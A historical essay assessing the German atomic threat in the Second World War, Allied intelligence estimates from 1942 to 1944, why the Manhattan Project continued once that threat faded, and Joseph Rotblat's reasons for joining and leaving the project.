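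Germany could not have built a uranium bomb, because it would have needed a complex like Oak Ridge. Oak Ridge took about two-thirds of the Manhattan Project's money and labour, and at the 1940 exchange rate it cost one and a half times as much as the V-2 programme. By the end of the war it was using close to 1 per cent of American electricity, which would have been about 3 per cent of Germany's supply. Allied bombers could hardly have missed a complex of that size.

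It is harder to say whether Germany could have made plutonium. Hanford cost about half as much as the V-2, so Germany could perhaps have afforded a similar effort. By June 1940, four years before the Normandy landings, German scientists had also read the Berkeley paper on the first step towards plutonium, and a physicist who knew the theory of fission could infer the rest from it.

In those four years the Germans would have had to solve several problems that they barely began to study:

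- **The reactor.** A 100-megawatt reactor would have needed about 80 days to make enough plutonium for one bomb. Germany never had the uranium metal or heavy water for a reactor of that size.
- **The chemistry.** Before reactors existed, only a cyclotron, a machine that accelerates particles, could make enough plutonium to study. Germany had none in operation except a very small accelerator in Bonn. It captured a working cyclotron in Copenhagen and an unfinished one in Paris, but Heisenberg blocked a plan to bring the Copenhagen machine to Germany. Wolfgang Gentner, the physicist who helped complete the Paris machine, kept the Uranium Club from using it.
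- **The separation plant.** Workers would probably have had to extract the plutonium in rock caverns to escape the bombing. The regime might have used prisoners without protection from the radiation, as Groves feared at the time. About 60,000 prisoners and forced labourers worked on the V-2, and a third of them died.
- **The bomb.** Reactor plutonium contains a form that gives off stray neutrons, which can set the bomb off too early and waste it. Los Alamos solved this with implosion, in which explosives all around the plutonium crush it inwards. The detonators must fire within about a millionth of a second of each other. German experts knew a great deal about shaped explosives, and this is one place where Popp and colleagues think Germany might have had an advantage.

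Popp and colleagues conclude that Germany might have had a few plutonium bombs in 1944 if it had started a coordinated, aggressive project by about mid-1940, but that even then success would have been very unlikely. At that point Germany had just defeated France and saw no need for a new weapon.

Their timetable could be too long or too short. It assumes that German scientists could not have worked faster than the Americans, who spent heavily on several methods at once because they did not know which would succeed. It also assumes no major delays, which is optimistic for a country under heavy bombing. The choice of deadline matters more. Popp and colleagues asked when bombs could have saved Germany from defeat, but the Allies also feared a single bomb on London, which would have been a catastrophe even in early 1945. Allowing for that moves the latest possible start to perhaps 1941. Popp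 and colleagues therefore overstate their findings when they write that the idea of a Hitler bomb has "absolutely no credibility". They show that a German bomb was a remote prospect by 1942, and that nobody had taken the steps that would have made it more likely.

### Whether the German scientists tried

Popp and colleagues maintain that the German bomb programme "was never started", and so did not fail. In *Hitler's Atomic Bomb* (2024), their main opponent, the American historian Mark Walker, describes the scientists as attempting to use fission for both energy and weapons. In a passage that Popp and colleagues quote, he writes that whether the Germans tried to build a bomb depends on what "try" means. In his account, the Nazi state did not try in the sense of making an enormous industrial effort, but the scientists did try in the sense of working as hard as they could with the materials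 they had.

Both sides agree that Germany never built the industry for a bomb. Walker argues that a new weapon had little priority while Germany was winning, and that once the war turned against it, the Army needed results quickly. His explanation doesn't depend on the scientists having been reluctant or incompetent.

Popp and colleagues reply that the scientists did not work as hard as they could have. They point out that the physicists published some 500 papers on nuclear physics and cosmic radiation during the war, and that Heisenberg found time for a book on cosmic rays. Two of the three have been arguing against Walker since 2015, so they are hardly neutral, but one of their arguments is hard to reconcile with his account. A shortage of materials can explain why Germany had no working reactor, but not why nobody properly calculated how much uranium-235 a bomb would need, since Frisch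 and Peierls did this in a few days with no materials. Walker's description therefore fits the reactor work, which Heisenberg continued until the last weeks of the war, while Popp and colleagues have the better case about the bomb.

The difference affects how close the danger was. If the scientists had had a sound design and lacked only money, Speer could have started a serious programme in June 1942 by changing his mind. Without a sound design, he would first have had to order the basic work that the British had done in 1940 and 1941.

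### The recordings at Farm Hall

Both sides cite conversations that the British secretly recorded in 1945 among ten German scientists held at Farm Hall, an English country house. The group included Heisenberg, Hahn, Harteck, Diebner and Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker, who was Heisenberg's close colleague and the son of the official mentioned in Einstein's letter.

Some of the best evidence comes from before the bombing of Hiroshima. In June 1945, Heisenberg asked the British officer in charge for a chance to tell British and American scientists about the Germans' latest theories. He evidently thought he had something to teach them, so he could hardly have believed he had just lost a race.

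When the news of Hiroshima arrived on 6 August, Heisenberg at first refused to believe that the bomb had anything to do with uranium. He suggested that the story came from "some dilettante in America". He doubted that the Americans could have tons of pure uranium-235. Hahn reminded Heisenberg that he had once said a bomb needed very little. About a week later Heisenberg produced a better calculation, but it was still inaccurate.

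Popp and colleagues take this as proof of a deep ignorance of bomb physics. Walker thinks much of the confusion arose because the BBC's reports lacked technical detail and the Germans desperately wanted to believe that nobody had outdone them. His explanation is fair for the first evening, when the men were in shock, but it explains less well why Heisenberg had no reliable figure ready after six years of uranium research.

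The recordings are much weaker evidence about motives. Weizsäcker proposed that they had failed because "all the physicists didn't want to do it, on principle". Hahn said at once that he did not believe it, and Erich Bagge, one of the younger men, later called it absurd for Weizsäcker to speak for everyone. Walker describes this conversation as the construction of a legend by men who would have to justify their war work to foreign colleagues. Heisenberg said, more believably, that in the spring of 1942 they would not have had the "moral courage" to ask the government for 120,000 men.

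### What the British knew

British scientists started looking for signs of a German bomb project two years before the Americans and formed a more accurate picture of it. In April 1940 the MAUD Committee drew up a list of German physicists a bomb project would need. British researchers then obtained German journals through neutral countries and searched university course lists for their names. A physicist who was still lecturing and publishing on other subjects was probably not working full time on a secret weapon.

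Peierls studied the journals for the first few years of the war. He later recalled that he had found no sign of a "crash program" and that the results were reassuring on the whole. Wartime documents support his memory. Probably in late 1941, his colleague Klaus Fuchs examined a German paper on the energy needed to separate isotopes and found no attempt to apply the analysis to a large plant. In August 1942 Fuchs and Peierls surveyed about six months of German publications and reported mostly minor matters. Fuchs did warn that the paper on isotopes might be a "blind", meant to mislead. These reports, which survive among the papers of two British project scientists, are some of the best evidence of what anyone on the Allied side believed at the time.

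Britain also had a human source in Paul Rosbaud, an Austrian who advised a scientific publisher in Berlin. He knew many of the leading physicists and passed information to British intelligence. R. V. Jones, the physicist who ran scientific intelligence for the Air Ministry, wrote after the war that Rosbaud had helped him conclude that German work never got beyond research. His account may well be right, but it rests on later testimony. The British secret service has not opened its files on Rosbaud, so historians cannot establish exactly what he reported or when.

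According to Houghton, who draws on Jones's memoir, the British knew who the leading German scientists were, that Germany had captured a large stock of uranium oxide in Belgium, and that it was trying to increase heavy-water production in Norway. But they found no evidence linking the scientists and materials to the huge industrial effort that a bomb required. British codebreakers read thousands of German messages and found no compelling sign of a bomb project either.

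### What the Americans believed in 1942 and 1943

American scientists reached much more alarming conclusions in June 1942 by reasoning from their own plans rather than from any sighting of a German plant. Harold Urey assumed that Germany had started a year earlier and worked as efficiently as the United States. A separation plant would take the Americans two years, so he estimated that the Germans needed only one more year. Eugene Wigner, a Hungarian-born physicist, concluded from a similar calculation that Germany would have the material for at least one bomb by the summer of 1943. Compton warned Bush that if the Germans knew what the Americans knew about plutonium, "they should be dropping fission bombs on us in 1943".

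That summer Bush looked for places in Germany with the cooling water and electricity that a factory for fissile material would need. None of the known additions to German power stations was large enough to suggest such a factory. But Germany had ample electricity, and a hidden plant could have drawn on the existing grid, so Bush decided in September that the search was getting nowhere. He was right that it proved little, since he would probably have found nothing whether or not a factory existed.

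In a report of 15 December 1942 asking the country's leaders for production money, he admitted that "almost no real information is available" and that any estimate of Germany's progress would be speculative. He then wrote that Germany might be six months or a year ahead. Houghton finds that American understanding was about the same in the summer of 1943 as it had been a year before.

In September 1943 General Marshall put Groves in charge of all American atomic intelligence. One of the first important new sources was the Danish physicist Niels Bohr, who reached the United States that December. Heisenberg had visited him in occupied Copenhagen in September 1941, and their accounts of the meeting conflict. In a letter he wrote after the war but never sent, Bohr recalled a firm impression that Germany was doing everything it could to develop atomic weapons under Heisenberg's leadership. Houghton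 gives no record of what Bohr told American intelligence and assumes that it matched the letter. If it did, the Americans received a frightening report from one of the world's most respected physicists, but its information was two years old and predated the German Army's decision to give up the uranium work.

### From Oppenheimer's letter to Strasbourg

The intelligence gathered in 1944 was mostly reassuring but seldom conclusive. The Alsos mission's first scientists went to southern Italy, where one physicist told them a colleague had said the Germans had tried and failed to make a nuclear explosive. Another said the Germans were relying on weapons they had at the start of the war. James Fisk, the mission's physicist, warned that his informants were not first-rate and that the Germans had told the Italians little.

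On 4 March 1944 Oppenheimer wrote to Major Robert Furman, who ran foreign intelligence for Groves, about a new article in a German physics journal. In it, two of Heisenberg's co-workers reported measurements of the half-life of uranium-238. Taken at face value, the article suggested that the Germans were very far behind, because they had openly published work that bore on a bomb. Oppenheimer saw this but cautioned that their apparent ignorance might be a "deliberate or a feigned or an enforced" one. The article was in fact a secret report from January 1942 that the Germans had declassified and printed unchanged. One of Popp's co-authors recently found Oppenheimer's letter.

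After the liberation of Paris in August, Joliot told Alsos that the Germans had made little progress. Samuel Goudsmit, the Dutch-born physicist who led the mission's scientists, thought Joliot knew nothing about work inside Germany. More worryingly, the Belgian mining company Union Minière reported the next month that over 1,000 tons of refined uranium had gone to Germany since June 1940. Before the war, German customers had bought less than a ton a month. The shipments were solid evidence that Germany had plenty of raw material, but very little evidence of a bomb, since Germany turned only a small part of its uranium into metal for reactors.

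Alsos reached Strasbourg on 25 November 1944. The Germans had set up a nuclear physics group at the university there, which included Weizsäcker. He had already gone, but the group had left some papers behind. Goudsmit found what he later described as ordinary gossip and memos between scientists, neither coded nor even secret. To a physicist, they strongly indicated that Germany would not have a bomb in time to affect the war, and they were the best evidence the Allies had yet obtained. Goudsmit wrote this description in 1947, but the papers came from inside the German project and were not written for Allied readers.

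Some doubt remained, and in December the Office of Strategic Services, the American wartime intelligence agency, sent Moe Berg, a former baseball player, to hear Heisenberg lecture in Zurich. Berg carried a pistol and was to decide whether to kill Heisenberg. He concluded that Germany had no advanced programme, and he did not shoot. The reviewers in Jackson, Gallagher and colleagues' *Book Review Roundtable*, a discussion of a later book by Houghton, date the end of American fears differently. Joshua Rovner writes that the Strasbourg papers finally convinced the Alsos team. Timothy McDonnell writes that fear of a German bomb drove the American programme until March 1945, and argues that the Americans became confident only once the invasion gave them access to German scientists and laboratories.

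Some doubt was still reasonable because Strasbourg was only an outpost of the German project. Heisenberg's institute had moved to the countryside around Hechingen, in southern Germany, which Allied troops did not reach until the spring. Until then nobody could rule out a hidden plant, though building one would have taken years, and no one had seen any such construction.

### Why reassuring evidence counted for so little

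American analysts found reasons to discount each kind of reassuring evidence. If they heard nothing about a German bomb, they assumed the Germans were guarding it closely. They even took their success in learning about German rockets as evidence of this secrecy, although the rockets were easier to discover because observers could see the test flights. When German physicists published papers on subjects that American censors would have banned, the analysts suspected a trick.

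Fuchs and Oppenheimer were right to mention possible deception, but it was a mistake to dismiss the evidence because of it. Suppose an analyst begins with a 50 per cent chance that Germany has a serious bomb programme. He thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that its physicists would keep publishing freely if there were no programme, and a 30 per cent chance if there were one, allowing for deception. Seeing the papers should then lower his estimate to 25 per cent. But if he assumes that any German programme would certainly publish such papers as cover, they cannot lower his estimate. He would also have to believe that dozens of scientists were keeping up the pretence for years.

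The Americans were also reluctant to take comfort in the absence of large factories. Oppenheimer told Furman that a German might have found a way to separate uranium "in his kitchen sink". Groves feared that the Germans would make plutonium quickly by ignoring safety. Both were sensible warnings against assuming that Germany would copy American methods. Yet the same officials used the American schedule to estimate how soon Germany would have a bomb, so they relied on their own experience only when it was alarming.

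Rovner defends their suspicion as reasonable because the Allies were already committed to destroying the Nazi regime. They had little more to lose by chasing a bomb that did not exist, while missing a real one could have been disastrous. This is a good argument for continuing to search and for attacking suspicious plants, but a poor one for raising the estimate itself. An official can say that a danger is unlikely but still worth guarding against. If he reports it as likely instead, the people who rely on him cannot properly weigh it against other dangers. The losses were not always small, either. When a Norwegian agent sank a ferry carrying heavy water in February 1944, 26 of the 53 passengers and crew drowned.

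The Allies also failed to pool what they knew. Groves wanted British information but gave back only as much as he had to, and his officers planned the Alsos mission without consulting the British. The British did not give the Americans direct access to their codebreaking. Rovner notes that the Americans therefore gave too little weight to the codebreakers' failure to find a German bomb programme. That failure was some of the strongest evidence available that no such programme existed, but only someone who knew how much German traffic the British were reading could recognise its strength.

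Rovner adds that Groves's intelligence unit may have had too narrow a view because it existed only to look for a German bomb. Groves also directed the American project, so he controlled both the bomb and most of the intelligence about the rival that had justified it.

Secrecy kept that news from most of the people building the bomb, even though scientists had been the first to fear a German bomb and had set up the original search for it. Groves allowed scientists to know only what they needed for their own tasks, and he chose Goudsmit for Alsos partly because Goudsmit knew nothing about the American project and could reveal nothing if captured. Intelligence about Germany went to Groves and a few senior officials, who had no routine for passing it to the laboratories. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist at Los Alamos, heard informally in late 1944 that the Germans had given up.

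### What a fair estimate would have been

A fair estimate of the German threat has to use only what the Allies could have known at the time, including what Britain knew but the United States did not. Feasibility was largely settled by 1942, so the estimate depends on how likely Germany was to make a serious attempt and how likely that attempt was to succeed before the war ended. The figures below are rough judgements.

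| Date | Chance of a serious attempt | Chance that it would succeed in time | Chance of a German bomb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1942 | 50% | 20% | 10% |
| End of 1943 | 20% | 15% | 3% |
| December 1944, after Strasbourg | 5% | 5% | 0.25% |

In mid-1942 the Allies knew that Germany had the physicists, uranium and heavy water, and they had Debye's account of the activity in Berlin. The evidence against a serious German effort was the journals and the absence of any known plant. It was reasonable to estimate an even chance of a serious attempt, but not to forecast a German bomb in 1943. The Americans did not expect their own bomb until 1944, and there was no evidence that Germany was far ahead of them.

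By the end of 1943 the case had weakened considerably. A German bomb in 1944 would have required large plants already under construction, and no one, including the codebreakers, had found any. Germany had restored the heavy-water plant in Norway after saboteurs damaged it that February, and American bombers attacked it in November. The restored plant was a reason for concern because a heavy-water reactor could make plutonium. But it produced only about 120 kilograms of heavy water a month, and at that rate it would have taken more than four years to fill even the small American reactor of 1944. Officials without access to the British evidence could reasonably have put the risk higher than 3 per cent, though not as high as they had in 1942.

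Other people would choose different numbers. Doubling both chances gives 40 per cent in mid-1942, 12 per cent at the end of 1943 and 1 per cent in December 1944. On any of these figures, a serious fear of Germany was justified in 1942, but by December 1944 even a pessimist had little reason to expect a German bomb.

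## Why the project continued after the German threat faded

On 30 December 1944, five weeks after the Alsos mission reached Strasbourg, Groves and Stimson briefed Roosevelt on the bomb. Groves expected the first weapons around the beginning of August 1945. Wellerstein (2013), in *Would the atomic bomb have been used against Germany?*, quotes an interview from the early 1960s in which Groves recalled being certain that the war in Europe would end before then. If so, the bomb would arrive too late to deter Germany. The work continued, and its leaders were already planning to use the bomb on Japan, although they did not fear a Japanese atomic bomb.

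### The change of target

The first known discussion of a target took place on 5 May 1943, at the end of a meeting of the Military Policy Committee. Bush, Conant and three officers, including Groves, were present. Most of them favoured dropping the first bomb on a concentration of the Japanese fleet at Truk, a naval base north of New Guinea. General Wilhelm Styer suggested Tokyo, but others wanted the bomb to sink in water too deep for easy salvage if it failed to explode. They preferred Japan to Germany because the Japanese, if they recovered an unexploded bomb, "would not be so apt to secure knowledge from it".

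Makhijani (1995), in *“Always” the target?*, calls this a blue-sky exercise but sees in it an early assumption that Japan would be the target. Wellerstein thinks the conversation was too loose to support a large conclusion. It took place more than two years before any bomb was ready, at a meeting that also dealt with finding Oppenheimer an administrative officer. Later Allied attacks made Truk irrelevant.

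The committee's reasoning also depended on fear of Germany. Its members wanted to keep a dud away from German physicists, who they thought could learn from it. In August 1943 the committee warned that Germany might have a usable bomb first, and that the United States might have to "stand the first punishing blows" before it could reply. So in 1943 the committee could think of Japan as the first target and still see Germany as the reason for building the bomb.

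In June 1943, Vannevar Bush told Roosevelt that the programme's emphasis would shift if they had Japan in mind instead of Germany, but he came away thinking that he had not got the idea across. In August, Roosevelt and Churchill signed the Quebec Agreement. In a clause that the U.S. State Department reprints, they promised not to use the bomb against third parties "without each other's consent". They were evidently thinking about using the bomb by then, but the clause named no target.

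Later in 1943 Captain William Parsons, who ran the project's ordnance work, chose the B-29 to carry the bomb. Official historians Hewlett and Anderson inferred that Japan was already the target, since the air force never intended the B-29 for Europe. But Parsons had few aircraft to choose from. The plutonium bomb weighed over five tons and was five feet wide, and Wellerstein guesses that the British Lancaster, the obvious alternative, was too narrow for it. Groves still considered the Lancaster a possible substitute in March 1944, which displeased General Henry Arnold, head of the Army Air Forces, who wanted an American aircraft. Whatever Parsons intended, his choice made an attack on Germany harder to arrange, because there were no B-29s in Europe.

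Roosevelt and Churchill named Japan as a possible target in a memorandum they signed in September 1944 at Roosevelt's home in Hyde Park, New York. They wrote that when a bomb was available, "it might perhaps, after mature consideration, be used against the Japanese", and that they would warn the Japanese that the bombardment would continue until they surrendered. They did not mention using it on Germany. Alsos found the Strasbourg papers two months later, so the papers cannot have caused the change of target.

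Even then the choice may not have been final. Groves said in the 1960s that at the December briefing Roosevelt, worried by the German offensive in the Ardennes, had asked whether he could bomb Germany too. According to Time's *The Bomb That Didn't Drop*, Groves described the president as "perfectly prepared" to do so. Groves recalled objecting that the Germans would do anything to shoot down and examine an unfamiliar aircraft, and that moving a large B-29 force to England would be a major undertaking. His notes from the time and Stimson's diary contain nothing about targets. Wellerstein believes the story but suspects that Groves worked out some of his objections later. If Roosevelt did ask, Groves was simplifying when he wrote to Stimson in April 1945 that the target "is and was always expected to be Japan".

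Detailed planning began that spring. The Target Committee (1945) held its second meeting in Oppenheimer's office at Los Alamos on 10 and 11 May, days after Germany's surrender. By late May it had listed Kokura Arsenal, Hiroshima, Niigata and Kyoto as the best targets, according to the US Energy Department's Office of Scientific and Technical Information (OSTI). The Interim Committee, an advisory group Stimson set up in May, recommended using the bomb as soon as possible and without warning, on a war plant surrounded by other buildings.

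### A gradual change of purpose

Wellerstein (2015) argues in *When did the Allies know there wasn't a German bomb?* that the project's purpose changed from deterring Germany to building a weapon for first use against a country that had no bomb. He finds no single date for the change because officials' fear of Germany faded gradually.

In January 1944 Groves agreed with the British that a German atomic weapon was unlikely. But he told Field Marshal John Dill, the senior British officer in Washington, that he could not safely disregard the possibility without first explaining away the reports that Germany had enough raw material and its scientists' early interest. That February Stimson told congressional leaders that "we are probably in a race with the enemy". In June he told some of the same men that the United States "had been in a serious race with Germany" in the early part of the effort.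 Wellerstein takes the past tense as a sign that Stimson was now using the German threat to justify earlier work. A change of tense in the notes from two briefings is slight evidence, but Bush also told the June meeting that the Americans were probably well ahead.

Wellerstein uses this history to defend scientists such as Szilard, who pressed for a bomb in 1939 but opposed using it in 1945. In his view, they had wanted protection from Hitler and had not changed their minds, but the government had since turned the bomb to another purpose.

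The argument works well for anyone who wanted only a deterrent, but less well for Szilard. In January 1944 he wrote to Bush that the world would have to control uranium deposits strictly, and that this would hardly be politically possible unless atomic bombs "have actually been used in this war". He does seem, then, to have changed his mind about using the bomb. It is also doubtful that the officials' purpose changed much. The MAUD Committee had recommended the bomb as a decisive weapon in 1941, and Stimson wrote after the war that the aim had always been to use it. Wellerstein's account is more convincing about the enemy officials had in mind than about their willingness to use the bomb.

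After the German threat faded, the Manhattan Project had both a new purpose and a great deal of momentum. A project can outlive its original purpose when its leaders find a new one that would justify the remaining work by itself. Momentum can also keep a project going, either because people carry on for the sake of what they have already spent or built, or because nobody is required to decide whether to stop.

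### Money and the fear of Congress

At its May 1943 meeting, the Military Policy Committee learned that the project would need roughly $850 million, far more than Bush had requested five months earlier. The members agreed not to report the new figure to higher authority yet because it was too uncertain. They planned a review for about August, which might cut some of the plants, particularly the upper stage of the gaseous diffusion plant at Oak Ridge. The minutes contain no suggestion of ending the project.

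As spending grew, officials worried about having to explain it. Senator Harry Truman wanted to investigate the project in 1944. When the War Department refused, he wrote to Stimson that the responsibility for any waste "rests squarely on the War Department". Jack Madigan, a War Department official, joked that Congress would not investigate the project if it succeeded, and would investigate nothing else if it failed. In March 1945 James Byrnes, director of the Office of War Mobilization, warned Roosevelt that a failed project would face "relentless investigation and criticism".

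Makhijani concludes that officials felt compelled to show that the bomb had a decisive effect on the war. The project had taken scarce resources from other war work, and at times it used more of the highest-priority ratings for supplies than all other programmes combined. Byrnes's biographer, David Robertson, writes that Byrnes wanted to use the bomb quickly to "show results". These men clearly felt the pressure, and their remarks show that an official who proposed stopping would have had to explain why the government had spent so much for nothing. But none of them was replying to a proposal to stop, so the remarks do not show that fear of Congress settled the matter.

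### Factories that reached output late

The plants took so long to build that they began producing useful amounts of fissile material just as the German threat was disappearing. The production dates below come from Popp and colleagues, and the spending figures come from the monthly accounts that Norris posted.

| Date | Production and spending | Germany and Japan |
|---|---|---|
| End of 1943 | The first electromagnetic unit at Oak Ridge is running, very inefficiently; spending has reached about $360 million | The British conclude that German work is going nowhere |
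| July to August 1944 | The Hanford construction camp houses 45,000 people; monthly spending peaks | Joliot tells Alsos that the Germans have made little progress |
| September 1944 | The first Hanford reactor starts, then shuts down for a time because xenon, a product of fission, absorbs its neutrons | Roosevelt and Churchill consider using the bomb on Japan |
| November to December 1944 | The second Hanford reactor starts; spending reaches about $1.3 billion | Alsos finds the Strasbourg papers |
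| January to February 1945 | The gaseous diffusion plant receives its first uranium gas; the third reactor starts; the first plutonium goes to Los Alamos | The war with Japan continues |
| Mid-August 1945 | Oak Ridge has produced about 70 kilograms of enriched uranium | Japan surrenders |

By the end of 1944 the government had spent about two-thirds of the project's eventual wartime cost of $2 billion but had produced almost no fissile material. Stopping then would have saved the last third but given up nearly everything the money was meant to buy. The money already spent was a reason to continue only because it had made finishing much cheaper than starting.

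The programme's output rose after December 1944 mainly because plants that the government had ordered in 1943 were starting up. The workforce had already peaked in June 1944 and spending in August. Makhijani (2025), in *The Nuclear Road Not Taken*, writes that the government accelerated the programme after December 1944 so that it could use the bombs during the war. This is only partly right, although operators did hurry production by often running the Hanford reactors above their planned power.

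In 1942 the Manhattan Project's scientists were racing to build a bomb before Germany did, but by 1945 the project's leaders were hurrying to finish one in time to use it against Japan. Wellerstein (2016) points out in *Historical thoughts on Michael Frayn's Copenhagen* that a delay of a few months would have left no bomb ready before the war ended.

Wellerstein also thinks that by the time Bohr arrived in December 1943, the project had too much momentum for news from Germany to stop it. He writes that even if Heisenberg had told Bohr outright that the Germans were not building a bomb, few people would have believed it without proof. The government had not yet spent most of the money, so past spending cannot explain all of the early momentum. Distrust of reassuring news probably explains more of it.

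### Japan and the Soviet Union

The war with Japan gave the leaders a new reason to finish the bomb. American troops were still suffering heavy casualties in the Pacific in the spring of 1945, and military planners believed that only an invasion would force an unconditional surrender. This reason did not depend on a race; Rotblat told Makhijani that the scientists never worried about a Japanese bomb.

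The remaining work would cost about $700 million, less than the federal government spent in three days. An official who thought the bomb had a fair chance of shortening the war by even a few weeks therefore also had good financial grounds for finishing it, regardless of the money already spent or what he believed about Germany. This calculation leaves out the dangers of creating such a weapon.

There is less evidence that the expected contest with the Soviet Union kept the work going. At Hyde Park, Roosevelt and Churchill rejected a proposal to tell the world about the bomb so that it could be controlled internationally, so they were already thinking about who would have it after the war. Rotblat later reported hearing Groves say in 1944 that the bomb's real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. Most of the other evidence comes from 1945. According to Robertson, Byrnes, as a member of the Interim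 Committee, opposed sharing any atomic research with the Soviet Union. The committee advised Truman to mention at Potsdam that the United States was preparing a new kind of weapon. By then the bomb was nearly finished, and these discussions were about how to handle Stalin.

The plants' output after Japan surrendered is better evidence that the leaders wanted more than victory in the Pacific. Between mid-August and the end of 1945, Oak Ridge produced another 165 kilograms of enriched uranium, more than twice its total output until then, and Hanford kept making plutonium. If defeating Japan had been the only purpose, the government could have shut the plants in August. It kept them running, as the MAUD Committee's members would have expected, since a government could want the bomb without having a particular rival.

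### Committees that did not have to ask

None of the project's main committees was responsible for deciding whether the work should continue. The Military Policy Committee supervised production and planned the bomb's use. Groves created the Target Committee to advise on how to use it. Stimson asked the Interim Committee, in words quoted by the Nuclear Museum, to study "the whole problem of temporary war controls and later publicity", along with postwar research, controls and legislation. Its members went beyond this and advised on using the bomb. All three committees could do their work well without considering whether the original reason for the project still held.

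In practice, Groves set the standard for dismissing the German threat. In his letter to Dill, he wanted every worrying report explained away first, which nobody could do until Allied troops had captured the laboratories and the scientists. By Wellerstein's account, Groves was not entirely convinced the threat was gone until the spring of 1945, after those captures. He was right to keep looking for a German bomb, but he did not set out in the letter what the project should do if the search found nothing.

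The president did not carry out that review either. Roosevelt left few records of what he thought the bomb was for, and he never told Truman about the bomb. Harvard's Program on Science, Technology and Society summarizes Wellerstein's later book, *The Most Awful Responsibility* (2025), as arguing that Truman took no part in the decision to use it. If this is right, Truman inherited a weapon, a target and a schedule, and the work could continue without his approval of any of them.

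A new purpose still explains why the leaders continued better than momentum alone does. They had considered Japan as a target since 1943, and Roosevelt and Churchill had put that possibility in writing before anyone had good proof about the state of Germany's bomb programme. They could have justified the remaining cost by pointing to the Pacific war, but momentum spared them from having to. They moved from one purpose to the other through practical choices about aircraft, schedules and targets, and apparently never compared finishing the bomb with stopping.

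### What kept the laboratories working

The scientists had different reasons because they knew much less. Makhijani interviewed several of them in 1995 about the 1943 discussion of Truk. Bethe, who had headed the theoretical division at Los Alamos, was amazed by it and said he had believed until the German surrender that Germany was the first target. Glenn Seaborg, whose team first isolated plutonium, remembered thinking the same, though he said the belief might have weakened as Germany's defeat neared. David Hawkins, the laboratory's wartime historian, recalled no discussions of targets among the scientists until well into 1945.

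These memories are from fifty years later and do not fully fit Wellerstein's view that Los Alamos scientists seem to have realised by the end of 1944 that Germany would not be the target. But the men had no obvious reason to invent their surprise, and Groves's rules kept most of the staff out of discussions about targets. The exceptions included Oppenheimer and the mathematician John von Neumann, who attended the Target Committee's May meeting, and Bethe, who joined them for one item.

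Makhijani asks how many scientists would have left in 1943 if they had known that Japan might be the first target, and concedes that nobody can answer. The May 1943 conversation was so tentative that news of it might have changed little. The intelligence about Germany was more important, because a scientist who did not know that the British had found no sign of a German bomb factory could go on working to beat Germany to the bomb long after Stimson had begun to speak of the race in the past tense.

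Curiosity also kept people working. Rotblat wrote in 1985 that many of his colleagues wanted to know whether their calculations were right. He had left the project, so he may have judged those who stayed a little harshly. But they did have an absorbing problem to finish. In April 1945 Groves was still reporting that scientific difficulties had delayed the implosion bomb, and until the July test nobody could be sure it would work.

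The months between Germany's surrender and the bombing of Hiroshima are the best test of what kept the staff going. Everyone knew that Hitler could not have a bomb, yet according to Makhijani (2025), no scientist quit when Germany was defeated. Some had met at Los Alamos to discuss the bomb's consequences, and others in Chicago wrote the Franck Report and signed Szilard's petition, but they argued about how to use the bomb, not whether to finish it. Some of the staff no doubt wanted to help end the war with Japan. For many others, momentum is the better explanation, because they had joined to stop Hitler and did not reconsider when he was gone. One of them was the physicist Richard Feynman. According to IEER, the research institute that Makhijani heads, Feynman wondered decades later why he had kept working without noticing that the project had already achieved its purpose.

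## The scientists who left, refused or objected

Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos in December 1944, more than four months before Germany surrendered, and many accounts call him the only scientist who quit the Manhattan Project on moral grounds. Other physicists had refused to join, and some who stayed tried to change what the government would do with the bomb.

### Why Rotblat joined

In Warsaw in early 1939, Rotblat detected the neutrons from fission himself and calculated that a chain reaction could be fast enough to cause an enormous explosion. In the National Security Archive's *Interview with Professor Joseph Rotblat*, recorded in 1998, he said he had tried to forget the idea because he thought scientists should not make such weapons, but he kept worrying that German scientists would have fewer scruples.

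That spring Rotblat moved to Liverpool to work under James Chadwick. He went home in August and showed his calculations to his former professor, Ludwik Wertenstein. Wertenstein could see nothing wrong with the physics, Rotblat told the historian Martin Sherwin (1989) in *Joseph Rotblat's Interview*. Wertenstein would not have done such work himself, but he left the decision to Rotblat. Rotblat had meant to bring his wife, Tola, back to England, but she was recovering from appendicitis and could not travel. He left without her, and she did not survive the war. His train was the last one allowed through Berlin before the invasion, according to his biographer, Andrew Brown (2025), in *The physicist who fought war and cancer*.

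Germany overran Poland within weeks, which overcame Joseph Rotblat's doubts. He took a plan for experiments to Chadwick in the autumn of 1939. He had already reached the argument for a counter-threat that Frisch and Peierls made independently some months later.

Rotblat accepted the race rationale in its narrowest form. He wanted the bomb only as a deterrent against Germany, so the work would have no purpose for him once Hitler could not have one. This gave him something close to a personal stopping rule, which the officials who wanted a decisive weapon did not have.

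Martin Underwood writes in his biography, *Joseph Rotblat* (2009), that after Hiroshima Rotblat decided even the narrow argument for building the bomb as a deterrent was wrong, since Hitler would have used his own whatever the consequences. If Rotblat was right, he should never have joined the project, and the same objection applies to Frisch and Peierls. But the objection rests on a guess about what Hitler would have done, and a threat of retaliation might still have influenced the officers who would have had to carry out his order.

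### What Groves said at dinner

Rotblat reached Los Alamos in early 1944 and at first lived with the Chadwicks, where Groves often came to dinner when he visited. Rotblat later wrote that at one of these dinners, in March 1944, Groves said the "real purpose" of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets, though he did not claim to remember the exact words. His account appeared in "Leaving the Bomb Project", a 1985 article for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, which the Nuclear Museum reprints in part as *Rotblat Account*. Rotblat was shocked because thousands of Russians were dying every day in the war against Germany, and he felt that this was a betrayal of an ally.

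Rotblat's wording varied over the years. He told Sherwin in 1989 that Groves had called this one purpose of the project, which is a much weaker claim. *Joseph Rotblat (Pugwash), 1994*, an interview with Metta Spencer, again gives it as the "true" purpose.

Groves had the opportunity to make the remark Rotblat attributed to him. In a comment beneath Wellerstein's *The "Doubts" of General Groves (1946)* (2012), the historian Stan Norris used Groves's records to show that he visited Los Alamos twice that March, and thought the second visit, from 25 to 29 March, the more likely occasion. Groves also held the opinion Rotblat reported. He testified in 1954 that he had regarded Russia as the enemy from about two weeks after taking charge and had run the project on that basis, though by then the Cold War had given him a reason to exaggerate his foresight. The historian Barton Bernstein has questioned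 Rotblat's memory, and Brown has suggested that Groves was testing Rotblat's loyalty. Groves probably did say something of the kind, but it is weak evidence of what the government wanted the bomb for.

Niels Bohr gave Rotblat a more considered reason to worry. Bohr used to come to Rotblat's room at eight in the morning to hear the BBC news on a special radio, and sometimes stayed to talk about the arms race he expected between East and West. Rotblat told Sherwin that until then he had thought only about stopping Germany.

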